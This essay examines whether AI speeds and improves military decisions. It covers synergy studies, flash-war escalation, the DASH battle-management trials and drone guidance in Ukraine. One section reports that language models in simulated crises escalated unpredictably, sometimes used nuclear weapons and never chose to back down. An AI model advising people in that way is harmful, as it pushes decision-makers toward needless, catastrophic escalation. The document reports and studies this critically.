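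Some human-AI teams do outperform both the person and the AI working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even a model that scored 39% alone improved people's results by an estimated 16 percentage points.

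The researchers then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. An officer who has ten seconds to accept or reject a recommendation is much closer to this second group. Conversation takes time, so a shorter deadline may remove what made the first group successful.

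Combining several people and AI systems is another way to outperform either a person or an AI working alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups did best, because people and AI systems make different kinds of errors. A command post could apply this by having several officers judge each target independently, though this would reduce force multiplication somewhat.

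### Does the slower side lose?

The most dramatic statement of the third premise is *On Hyperwar* (2017), an article by John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur. They used "hyperwar" to mean a conflict in which machines make nearly all the decisions and Boyd's OODA loop becomes almost instantaneous. The article opens with an imagined attack by a swarm of drones on an American destroyer, which doesn't see the swarm coming because a cyberattack has already corrupted its sensors and locked its defences. The story is effective, but it illustrates bad information at least as well as slow decisions, because a faster computer reading the same corrupted sensors would not have saved the ship.

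Chinese officers were making similar predictions. They described "intelligentized" war, in which every part of a force uses AI, as the stage after mechanised war and "informationized" war, which depends on networks and data. China's 2019 defence white paper said that this kind of war was on the horizon. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania wrote that some Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for human minds to keep up, so that commanders would have to hand most decisions to machines.

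Work had predicted in 2015 that authoritarian governments would favour full automation because they distrust their own people. The Chinese writing only partly supports this. Kania thought China's army might be more willing than America's to remove people from decisions, partly because it was short of skilled personnel, but she also found officers who wanted people and machines to work together. Articles by individual officers are also weak evidence of what a government will do.

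Kania also found that Chinese strategists had studied the Third Offset closely. Work cited Chinese investment in robotics and a Russian general's prediction of fully robotic units. Each side was using the other's plans as a reason to hurry, which can leave both worse off. Suppose two forces each spend 60 seconds checking before they fire. If one cuts this to 10 seconds, it gains an advantage, so the other does the same. Neither then has an advantage, and both have 50 fewer seconds to check.

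Whether moving first helps depends on the weapons. A side that can destroy the enemy's missiles before they launch has a strong reason to hurry. If both sides can absorb an attack and still respond, a few seconds matter much less, and governments can gain time with shelters, spare communications and dispersed forces. The premise that the slower side loses is fairly convincing for a duel between two ships but much weaker for a war between two countries, which may last for years.

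### Flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, argued in *Army of None* (2018) that fast systems could escalate a conflict by accident. He called the result a flash war, after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and largely recovered, mostly within half an hour.

According to the US regulators' report on the crash, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its selling speed on the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster. Each program was following its instructions. The fall ended after the futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time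 to return.

The same thing could happen between armed forces if each side's machines respond a little more forcefully than the other's. A simple model is:

> force after *n* exchanges = initial force × *r*ⁿ

Here *r* is the strength of each response relative to the action that provoked it. If *r* is 1.2, the twentieth response is about 38 times as strong as the first action. If *r* is 0.8, the twentieth is about 1% as strong and the incident dies out. Speed doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't cause the escalation. But it does determine how long governments have to notice the escalation and call each other, which is 20 days at one exchange a day and 20 minutes at one exchange a minute.

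Scharre's main worry about the comparison was that no authority can pause a war or reverse the deaths, whereas an exchange can halt all trading and cancel some of the trades. A flash war is less likely than a flash crash, however, because ships and aircraft take time to move and run out of missiles. Runaway escalation, of which there is no clear case yet, is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, where neither limit applies, or between forces that already have many weapons aimed at each other.

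### Wargames with people and with language models

In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong and colleagues. They ran a wargame set in a future East Asia where the United States, China and their neighbours all had highly autonomous forces. The speed of those forces led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The researchers also thought machines would be worse than people at recognising when an opponent was trying to de-escalate.

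Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. Giving up control can be a useful threat, because an opponent can't persuade a machine not to respond. But governments might therefore remove people from decisions during a crisis, when human judgement would be most valuable. We can't estimate from one wargame how often any of this would happen, but it can show how it might happen and that informed players find such moves tempting.

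Later researchers replaced the players with language models. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024) had models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (*Human vs. Machine*, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

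Newer models were no more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models, including GPT-5.2, against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but much more aggressive when there was a deadline. If this holds when models advise real commanders, a short deadline would affect the model's advice as well as the commander's judgement.

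The game results may not carry over to real crises. A model that identifies the scenario as a game has no reason to avoid nuclear war, and small changes to the instructions can change how it plays. Human players also use nuclear weapons more readily in games than governments have in reality. The results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions in a crisis, but they don't show how likely war is.

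### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, an economist and a political scientist, questioned the assumption behind all three premises, that better AI makes people less important. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they described AI as a technology that makes predictions easier to produce. When something becomes easier to produce, the things people use with it become more valuable. For prediction, these are data and judgement. By judgement, they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much.

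A decision to attack shows the difference. If doing nothing counts as zero, attacking is worthwhile on average when:

> probability that the target is valid > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Here the harm is what hitting the wrong target would cost, and the benefit is what hitting the right one would gain. Software can estimate the probability that a target is the right one, but it can't determine how bad it would be to kill a family by mistake. If a commander considers killing the family nine times as bad as destroying a missile launcher is good, the threshold for striking is 90%, and if the commander considers it 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. A target that the software rates at 95% meets only the lower threshold. A force that processes 1,000 targets a day applies this judgement 1,000 times, so getting it right matters more than when the force processed ten.

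Goldfarb and Lindsay concluded that the right division of labour depends on the quality of the data and the clarity of the judgement:

| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automate the decision | People decide, with AI predictions |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | People decide |

A missile approaching a warship on the open sea belongs in the top left. The Patriot missile defense system in 2003 was probably in the bottom left, since everyone agreed that it should shoot down missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but it couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Choosing whether to bomb an occupied building belongs on the right, however good the data are.

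Goldfarb and Lindsay show why a force that cuts back on judgement will make worse use of its AI, but they do not show that armed forces will exercise more judgement as it becomes more valuable. A force under pressure may cut back anyway. A commander can set a threshold once and never revisit it, or an approver can accept whatever the software has ranked highest.

They also expected opponents to attack the data and the judgement directly, through deception and manipulation, so they predicted that wars with AI would involve much uncertainty and organisational friction and would rarely be the quick robotic contests of hyperwar. An enemy that decides more slowly could still put out decoys, and the faster side would waste its missiles on them sooner.

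## 2018 to 2025: Trials in the air, with swarms and in command posts

While strategists argued about whether AI would make people more or less important in war, the US military ran trials in which people and software worked on the same tasks. These trials can measure response time, throughput or the quality of decisions, but organisers tend to report a quicker answer or a longer list of options as a better decision.

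### Dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest in which programs written by eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range, using only guns. The winning program came from Heron Systems, a small American company. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds without taking a hit.

Five rounds against one pilot is a small sample. A program that beat this pilot only 55% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of winning all five. The simulator also favoured the program, which received the exact position and speed of both aircraft at every moment, while the pilot had to track the opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The program had flown only in simulation, whereas the pilot had learned in real aircraft and couldn't feel this one move.

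The program also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 200 metres a second each, the distance between them falls from about 900 metres to 150, the limits of the simulator's firing range, in under two seconds. Software with perfect data can aim in that time, and a crash in the simulator endangered no one.

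A real uncrewed aircraft would keep some of these advantages, since it has nobody on board to black out or die, but it wouldn't have perfect knowledge of the enemy's position. The contest mainly measured response time and skill in manoeuvring and aiming. It didn't test any decision about whether to shoot, because the only other aircraft was always an enemy.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved this kind of software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that a computer can fly. Between December 2022 and September 2023, they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of code. In the 2023 dogfights, the X-62A and an F-16 flown by a person came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to switch the software off, but they didn't need to during the dogfights. DARPA didn't announce who won. The main aim was to test whether the software could fly aggressively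 while obeying the safety rules that human pilots must follow, so the flights provide better evidence about safe flying than about speed.

Such software also helps pilots only if they are willing to leave it on. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot turned his off because he was convinced it would endanger him. His decision may have been sensible, or it may have been a case of algorithm aversion.

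The Air Force wants to use this technology in collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics and Anduril each flew a prototype in 2025. At the start of 2026 both were still in flight testing, and the Air Force planned to make its first production decision that fiscal year. Planners initially assumed two uncrewed jets for each crewed fighter, each costing perhaps a quarter to a third as much as an F-35.

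One pilot would then have three aircraft, but the multiplier may be well below three. Suppose the fighter carries six missiles and each uncrewed jet carries two. The pilot then has ten missiles instead of six, a multiplier of about 1.7. The jets could be worth more than that if they let the pilot stay out of danger, or less if directing them distracts the pilot from flying. A prototype's first flights can't settle this, because it would take trials that compare the same pilots with and without the jets, against an enemy who tries to jam the link between pilot and jets.

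### One operator and more than 100 vehicles

Robert Work had wanted a single mission commander to direct a whole swarm, and DARPA's OFFSET programme tested whether that was possible. It aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. In the last of its six field experiments, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a team led by Raytheon had one operator direct 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones.

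Working in virtual reality, the operator chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and software picked the vehicles and planned their routes. This avoids the limit in the fan-out formula, which assumes that every machine needs its own share of the operator's attention. If 130 drones work in groups of ten, the operator has 13 groups to look after. Researchers led by Julie Adams of Oregon State University estimated workload from body sensors and found that the operators were overloaded only a small part of the time.

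OFFSET therefore supports the force multiplication argument, at least for searching and surrounding buildings. But the ratio of 160 vehicles to one operator overstates the saving in personnel, because the trial also needed people to launch, recover, recharge and repair the vehicles and to monitor their safety.

The trial also did not test the hardest part of the operator's job in a war. Tags and beacons stood in for enemies and bombs, so a mistake killed nobody. Grouping the drones reduces the number of orders the operator gives, but not the number of targets to approve. If each of 130 armed drones found one possible target in an hour, and the operator took a minute to approve each, the approvals would take 130 minutes. The operator would have to approve targets in batches, spend less time on each or skip some.

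Replicator, a later programme, was meant to supply the machines. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced in August 2023 that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. The budget was about $1 billion over two years. At the August 2025 deadline, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

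Even if Replicator had delivered every machine it planned, that wouldn't have shown that a few people could do the work of many. Its purchases included the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone that an operator guides and commits to its target. A force that buys 1,000 of these and assigns one to each operator gets more firepower per dollar, but it needs 1,000 operators to use them all at once. The Pentagon recognised this and in late 2024 hired three companies to write software for coordinating large groups of drones. But Replicator's public target was to deliver a certain number of machines by a set date. That measured production, but not how much soldiers could do with the machines, how fast they could respond or how well they made decisions.

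### Scarlet Dragon and the 2,000 people of 2003

In the 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System reportedly matched a 2003 cell of more than 2,000, a 100-fold multiplier. Probasco based this account on interviews and on watching one development exercise in June 2023, and gave no times or target counts for either group.

The larger number looks very much like the staff of an entire headquarters. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the invasion, the coalition's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. They planned and ran the whole air campaign, including 41,404 sorties, in-flight refuelling, the division of the airspace, and search and rescue. The cell that handled urgent targets was one part of this centre. The multiplier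 for comparable work would be about 5 if the cell had 100 members and about 10 if it had 200.

The argument for the larger figure is that the cell couldn't have worked alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes the cell working with the centre's other planners before any attack was approved. That's a reason to count some of those planners, but not the people arranging leaflet drops. The same reasoning supports counting the engineers and intelligence staff that the corps's 20 people relied on.

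The tasks differed as well. In 30 days the centre carried out 842 missions, or 28 a day. Of these, 156 were against its most urgent targets (Iraqi leaders, terrorists and suspected weapons of mass destruction) and 686 were against other targets that were mobile or had suddenly become important. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) reported at the time that the team had to estimate the risk to civilians from each strike and find a way to reduce it. In Scarlet Dragon, units worked up from simple simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets, which have no civilians living nearby and are not hidden the way Iraqi officials were.

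The exercises were also built around efficiency. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the developers on how efficiently the force found and struck targets, which left them free to change the design. This is a sensible way to manage software, but it measures throughput. Probasco recounts one episode that concerned quality, in which soldiers noticed that an image-recognition algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They caught the decline because they were looking closely at the algorithm's output.

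CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the comparison with 2003 the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but it quotes Probasco's account and so adds no second measurement. It also includes a remark from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, that helps to test the figure. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

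Taken literally, this sets a limit of the kind that Licklider's diary implied. If software took over all the gathering, each analyst could handle about 33 times as many targets (1 ÷ 0.03) without giving any of them less thought. A multiplier of 100 would need something more, such as software that also does two-thirds of the analysis, a narrower task or less thought per target. Cukor was speaking loosely, so the exact limit doesn't mean much. But even a 30-fold gain would be extraordinary, and it is easier to believe than a 100-fold gain on the same work.

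### How the DASH trials worked

The US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) focus on battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each of the three trials in 2025 tested software for one of those 13 decisions.

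| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What could we do about this object? | Which weapon or aircraft should we use? | What full plan would support that choice? |
| Software teams | Four companies and one military team | Six companies and one military team | Six companies and one military team |
| Reported speed | Teams with software decided seven times faster | Software answered in under 10 seconds | Software answered in under a minute |
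| Reported quality | Software errors similar to human errors | Similar to human errors; one tool about 70% valid | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |

The trials took place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas so that companies could take part without security clearances. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools while the companies watched. Over the two weeks, the companies wrote software and tested it on similar scenarios, and the battle managers told them what was wrong with it.

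This is a good way to develop software quickly, but the crews always worked without the software first, which makes its effect harder to measure. By the time they used it, they had practised on a similar problem and spent days explaining the work to engineers. Some of their improvement may have come from that practice. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half of the crews start with the software.

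In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force's public-affairs staff, reports the results of DASH 1, which involved American and Canadian battle managers. Average decision time fell sevenfold for teams with software. The software responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as people did alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. The dilemmas ranged from striking an enemy target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

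Only the first of these figures describes people working with the software, while the other two compare the software with people. Those two also overlap, since a tool that addresses twice as many dilemmas would likely produce about twice as many solutions. Per dilemma, the software produced at most 1.5 times as many valid solutions as people did.

### DASH 2: 300 options for each problem

DASH 2 dealt with matching weapons to targets, which is hard because one strike may need two kinds of weapon on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. According to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, an article from the U.S. Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced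 more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

Officials' figures for the gain in speed don't match. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the project, said people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and software about 8 seconds to produce ten. That is 120 times faster for each set of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the gain at about 400 times per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave a 16-fold speed-up in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A battle manager there recalled the process taking about 10 minutes without the software.

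The quantities don't match either. A crew that produces three plans in 16 minutes would produce about 11 in an hour, and 6,000 is more than 500 times that. The 30-fold figure may be an average over all seven teams' tools, most of which presumably produced fewer plans, or it may count something other than complete plans. The software was much faster in every account, but the accounts don't support a precise multiplier.

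Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. Twenty problems in an hour also leaves three minutes for each one. If the crew spent all of that time reviewing options, they would have had this long:

| Way of reviewing | Options each person examines | Seconds per option |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads every option | 300 | 0.6 |
| Five people divide the options | 60 | 3 |
| One person reads the ten ranked highest | 10 | 18 |
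| One person reads the three ranked highest | 3 | 60 |

Nobody can judge a plan for an airstrike in 0.6 seconds. At a more reasonable 30 seconds each, one person would need 50 hours to review all 6,000 plans.

The designers knew this, and the software ranked its options by the commander's intent and the state of the battle. A battle manager could choose from the top of the list, so the ranking largely determines the choice. If someone considers three options out of 300, the software has rejected the other 99% before a person sees them. Whether that's acceptable depends on how well the ranking reflects what the commander wants, which the published figures don't cover.

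A long list of options may also contain fewer real alternatives than it seems to. Ten aircraft, six weapons and five routes give 300 combinations, many of which would differ only slightly. A person who offers three plans has usually thrown out the near-duplicates.

The best argument for generating hundreds of options is that most can serve as backups, so people don't need to read them all at once. Ohlund has said that the software explores many plans and the force carries out only some, which keeps the others open as events develop. If the enemy shoots down a tanker aircraft, the software can drop every plan that relied on it and move the next one up the list. That would be useful because people do this slowly, but having backups doesn't make the commander's first choice any better informed.

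### What 70% valid means

The Department of War reported that the software was as accurate as people in DASH 2. It estimated that in one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That improvement sounds plausible for software that its makers had written in two weeks.

If a tool with 70% validity produced 300 options for a problem, 90 of them would be invalid. At 90% validity, 30 would be. Suppose the battle manager looks at the top three options, and the errors are spread at random through the list. At 70% validity, the chance that all three are invalid is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the battle manager will nearly always have at least one valid option. But the chance that all three are valid is only 34%, so picking one without checking would be risky.

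The errors were probably systematic. Claude gave the example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when they may not be able to detect the target. In DefenseScoop's account of the series, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit hosting the trials, said some results were inaccurate because the Air Force hadn't supplied weather variables. Without data on cloud cover, the software may put infrared weapons in all three of its top-ranked options, leaving the battle manager no sound choice among them.

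Errors with a common cause are easy to fix once someone notices them, but dangerous until then. A battle manager who knows about the cloud cover can reject every infrared option at once, without reading them. This works only because the manager has information that didn't come from the software. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado jet in 2003 had almost no such information.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, proposed a design rule in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He argued that the uses of AI should be narrow enough that operators still have a good sense of what the results should look like, so that they can check them.

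Cropsey's rule conflicts with one of the main reasons for using the software. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that if he needed to investigate something, he would automatically think of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He valued software that suggested options he wouldn't have thought of, but said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. So people are often least able to check the suggestions that add the most to what they know. The Air Force could have someone who knows the system check such a suggestion, but that would take time and another member of staff.

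Some tools also explained their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. An explanation helps if it lets a person spot an error, for example by mentioning an infrared seeker on a cloudy day. If it raises confidence equally in good and bad recommendations, it worsens automation bias.

"Valid" also appears to mean only that a plan would work, given the aircraft, weapons, fuel and time available. A workable plan can still be unlawful or unwise. Battle managers consider the risk to civilians when they choose a weapon, but a validity percentage doesn't measure how well the tools or the people weighed that risk.

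### DASH 3: software against people under stress

The software's strongest result came in DASH 3, where the task was to build whole plans, including refuelling, jamming and routes. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Ohlund reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

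Ohlund explained to reporters why the comparison was hard on the human operators. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the office was unclassified, the operators also had to work with approximations of their usual data. They had read about these in about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but some forgot or misremembered what they had read.

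The best tool had more help, because its developers had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The study also compared the best of several tools with the typical performance of people. The best crew's figure might have been well above 48%, and the average tool's was presumably below 97%. The simulation again left out weather, though staff introduced some of its effects by hand, such as closing an airfield.

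The result is still informative, because real battles are stressful and unfamiliar, and real staff forget things. A tool that tracks every missile's range and every tanker's fuel would probably keep its advantage in a fairer test, though the gap would be smaller with experienced planners working on familiar problems. The trial measured response time and one kind of decision quality, which is more than most earlier trials measured.

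Henley gives one figure for the quality of people's plans and another for the best tool's, but none for the plans that operators chose or corrected with the software's help. This matters because Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger partner. People who can produce a valid plan only 48% of the time may not be much better at recognising one.

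A long list of options makes the reviewer's job easier in one respect, because reviewers can reject any plan they doubt, provided they have time to look. Suppose the best tool produces 1,000 plans, of which 30 are invalid. Reviewers catch 20 of the 30 but also reject 100 good plans by mistake. Of the 880 plans left, ten are invalid, so the share of bad plans has fallen from 3% to 1.1%. Losing the 100 good plans matters little to a force that needs one and still has hundreds.

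First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. Using the software this way is more modest than choosing from its list, and probably safer, because a person who has to finish a plan is likely to learn how the plan works. Finishing it takes time, so the whole team would gain less speed than the gap between one minute and 19 minutes suggests.

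### Joining the steps together

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is one of 13 steps. If software did all 13 and got each right 97% of the time, about 67% of the results would be sound (0.97¹³). At 90% per step, about 25% would be. These figures assume that an error at any step spoils the result, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them along the way. More results would be sound if someone checked the work and corrected errors between steps. A person who sees only the final plan has to find an error that could have entered at any of the 13 steps.

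In May 2026 the Air Force combined three steps in a follow-up trial called MASH: deciding what to do about an object, choosing the means and building the plan. Space Force personnel worked alongside Air Force battle managers. Captain Adam Sochia, an Air Force battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that the full analysis was still under way.

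Five or six tasks in an hour is a more believable and more useful figure than a 400-fold gain, because it describes what a team of people finished. It also leaves roughly ten minutes per task, which could be enough for a serious check. But the figure is one participant's recollection, and the operators had presumably improved during the week of practice in between. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* also reports that the plans increased in both number and quality in the second week, after developers had changed the software in response to the operators' comments.

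### Who has checked the results

Nobody outside the Air Force appears to have published an evaluation of the DASH trials. The closest thing to an outside evaluation is the work of the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance and workload in DASH 2. Its scientists don't work for the companies that wrote the software, so they have less reason to overstate how well it works. But the laboratory belongs to the service that wants the tools, and its role in the trials has grown. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the laboratory co-led a later trial, built the software that connected the companies' tools and analysed the results.

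Reporters have provided some outside scrutiny. DefenseScoop watched part of DASH 2 and reported that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The War Zone contrasted Claude's caution about plans that wouldn't work with an official press release from a few days earlier, in which a colonel on the project said the trial "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Reporters could describe what they saw and question officials but couldn't rescore the plans. The Air Force hasn't named the companies, and its articles on the 2025 trials leave out how many crews took part and whether the scorers knew which plans came from software.

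Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the host unit's director of operations, would say that this expects too much of an early experiment. He told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his unit goes in to discover new things. That is a fair defence of the trials, which have probably taught the Air Force much about what software to buy, but a weaker defence of using their percentages as evidence that software plans better than people do. Those working on the wider effort to connect the services' command systems have also had trouble learning from such experiments. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found "limited awareness" of the lessons from experiments, according to CSIS.

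The published DASH figures don't measure how far crews' ability to catch a mistake falls as their time runs out. A trial could measure this without better software. Crews would work on the same problems in random order, some with the tool and some without. The organisers would slip unsound plans into the top of the ranking and count how many the crews approved, first with ten minutes for each problem and then with one. Judges who didn't know where each plan came from would score the final choices.

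## 2022 to 2025: Ukraine and Gaza

Trials such as DASH assumed that people and machines could communicate. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between them, which has given armed forces a third reason for autonomy, besides response time and force multiplication. In Gaza, Israel's aircraft faced no serious air defences and most targets were buildings, so the case for software there rested almost entirely on force multiplication.

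### Why drones steer themselves at the end

The most common strike weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera and usually crashes into the target. The pilot is most likely to lose contact just before impact. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of 200 or 300 metres. If a drone flies at 25 metres a second, the pilot can't steer it for about ten seconds while it crosses 250 metres of jamming. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends.

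Automatic terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video feed and locks on to it. Software on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it, so the drone no longer needs the radio. One company, The Fourth Law, sells a camera and small computer that do this for $50 to $100.

This device compensates for a jammed connection, so neither speed nor force multiplication explains its use. A pilot with perfect reflexes and only one drone to fly would still lose it to the jammer. Both armies also use drones that trail a long optical fibre, which removes the need for autonomy by letting the pilot steer until impact despite the jamming.

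The other two motives also apply. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 to 45 metres, so a pilot chasing it is always aiming at an old position. Skilled pilots are also scarce. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, whereas soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. Russia has many more soldiers, so Ukraine has a strong reason to want weapons that novices can use.

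### How much the guidance helps

The people CSIS interviewed put the hit rate at 10–20% without automatic guidance and 70–80% with it. If each attempt is independent, the average number of drones needed for one hit is:

> drones per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate

That gives five to ten drones per target without guidance and fewer than two with it, which fits the interviewees' estimate of a drop from eight or nine to one or two.

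These are the best figures available, but they come from interviews, some with companies that sell the equipment. Nobody seems to have compared the same pilots on similar targets with and without it. According to the paper, highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time by hand, so for them the gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from making up for skill that most pilots lack. The founder of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his products, and called the results preliminary.

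Hit rates can also fall quickly when the enemy adapts. The maker of the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range drone, said in June 2026 that the drone's success rate had dropped from about 70% to 10% as Russian air defences adjusted, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. The figures don't transfer to FPV drones, because the FP-1 has to get past air defences over a much longer distance, but any measured hit rate may be out of date within months.

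Guidance multiplies force by raising the hit rate, without letting anyone fly more drones. CSIS reported in 2026 that a typical strike with one FPV drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. With a crew of four and a 15% hit rate, each hit takes about 27 person-missions (4 ÷ 0.15). If guidance raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit takes about five, so the same crew gets five times as many hits from the same number of missions. The Fourth Law's founder hopes full autonomy will eventually multiply Ukraine's FPV forces a hundredfold, which would require one person to direct many drones.

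In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. Breaking Defense reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

### What the pilot still decides

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the particular vehicle or trench, which makes the drone semi-autonomous under the US definitions. Like the captain who switches a gun to automatic, the pilot decides in advance, but about one target and less than a minute or two ahead. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link works, but if it fails, nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

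Locking on from further away keeps the drone clear of the jammer but gives the pilot a worse view. According to CSIS, target-recognition software used to work at about 300 metres and now works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. For a drone flying at 25 metres a second, that raises the time between lock-on and impact from 12 seconds to 40, or 80 at the longest range. On a cheap camera with 720 pixels across a 90-degree view, a six-metre truck is about nine pixels wide at 300 metres and three at 1 kilometre. Software may be able to follow three pixels, but a pilot can't tell from them whether the truck is an ambulance. Better cameras would reduce this problem but raise the price of the drones, which are attractive because they are cheap.

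By mid-2025 even drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A year later, CSIS found that target recognition and navigation aids had become routine in Ukraine but that no one had fielded a drone that did everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. It thought Russia's V2U had come closest, but elsewhere in the same paper it calls Russia's systems fully autonomous, so it is unclear how autonomous the V2U is.

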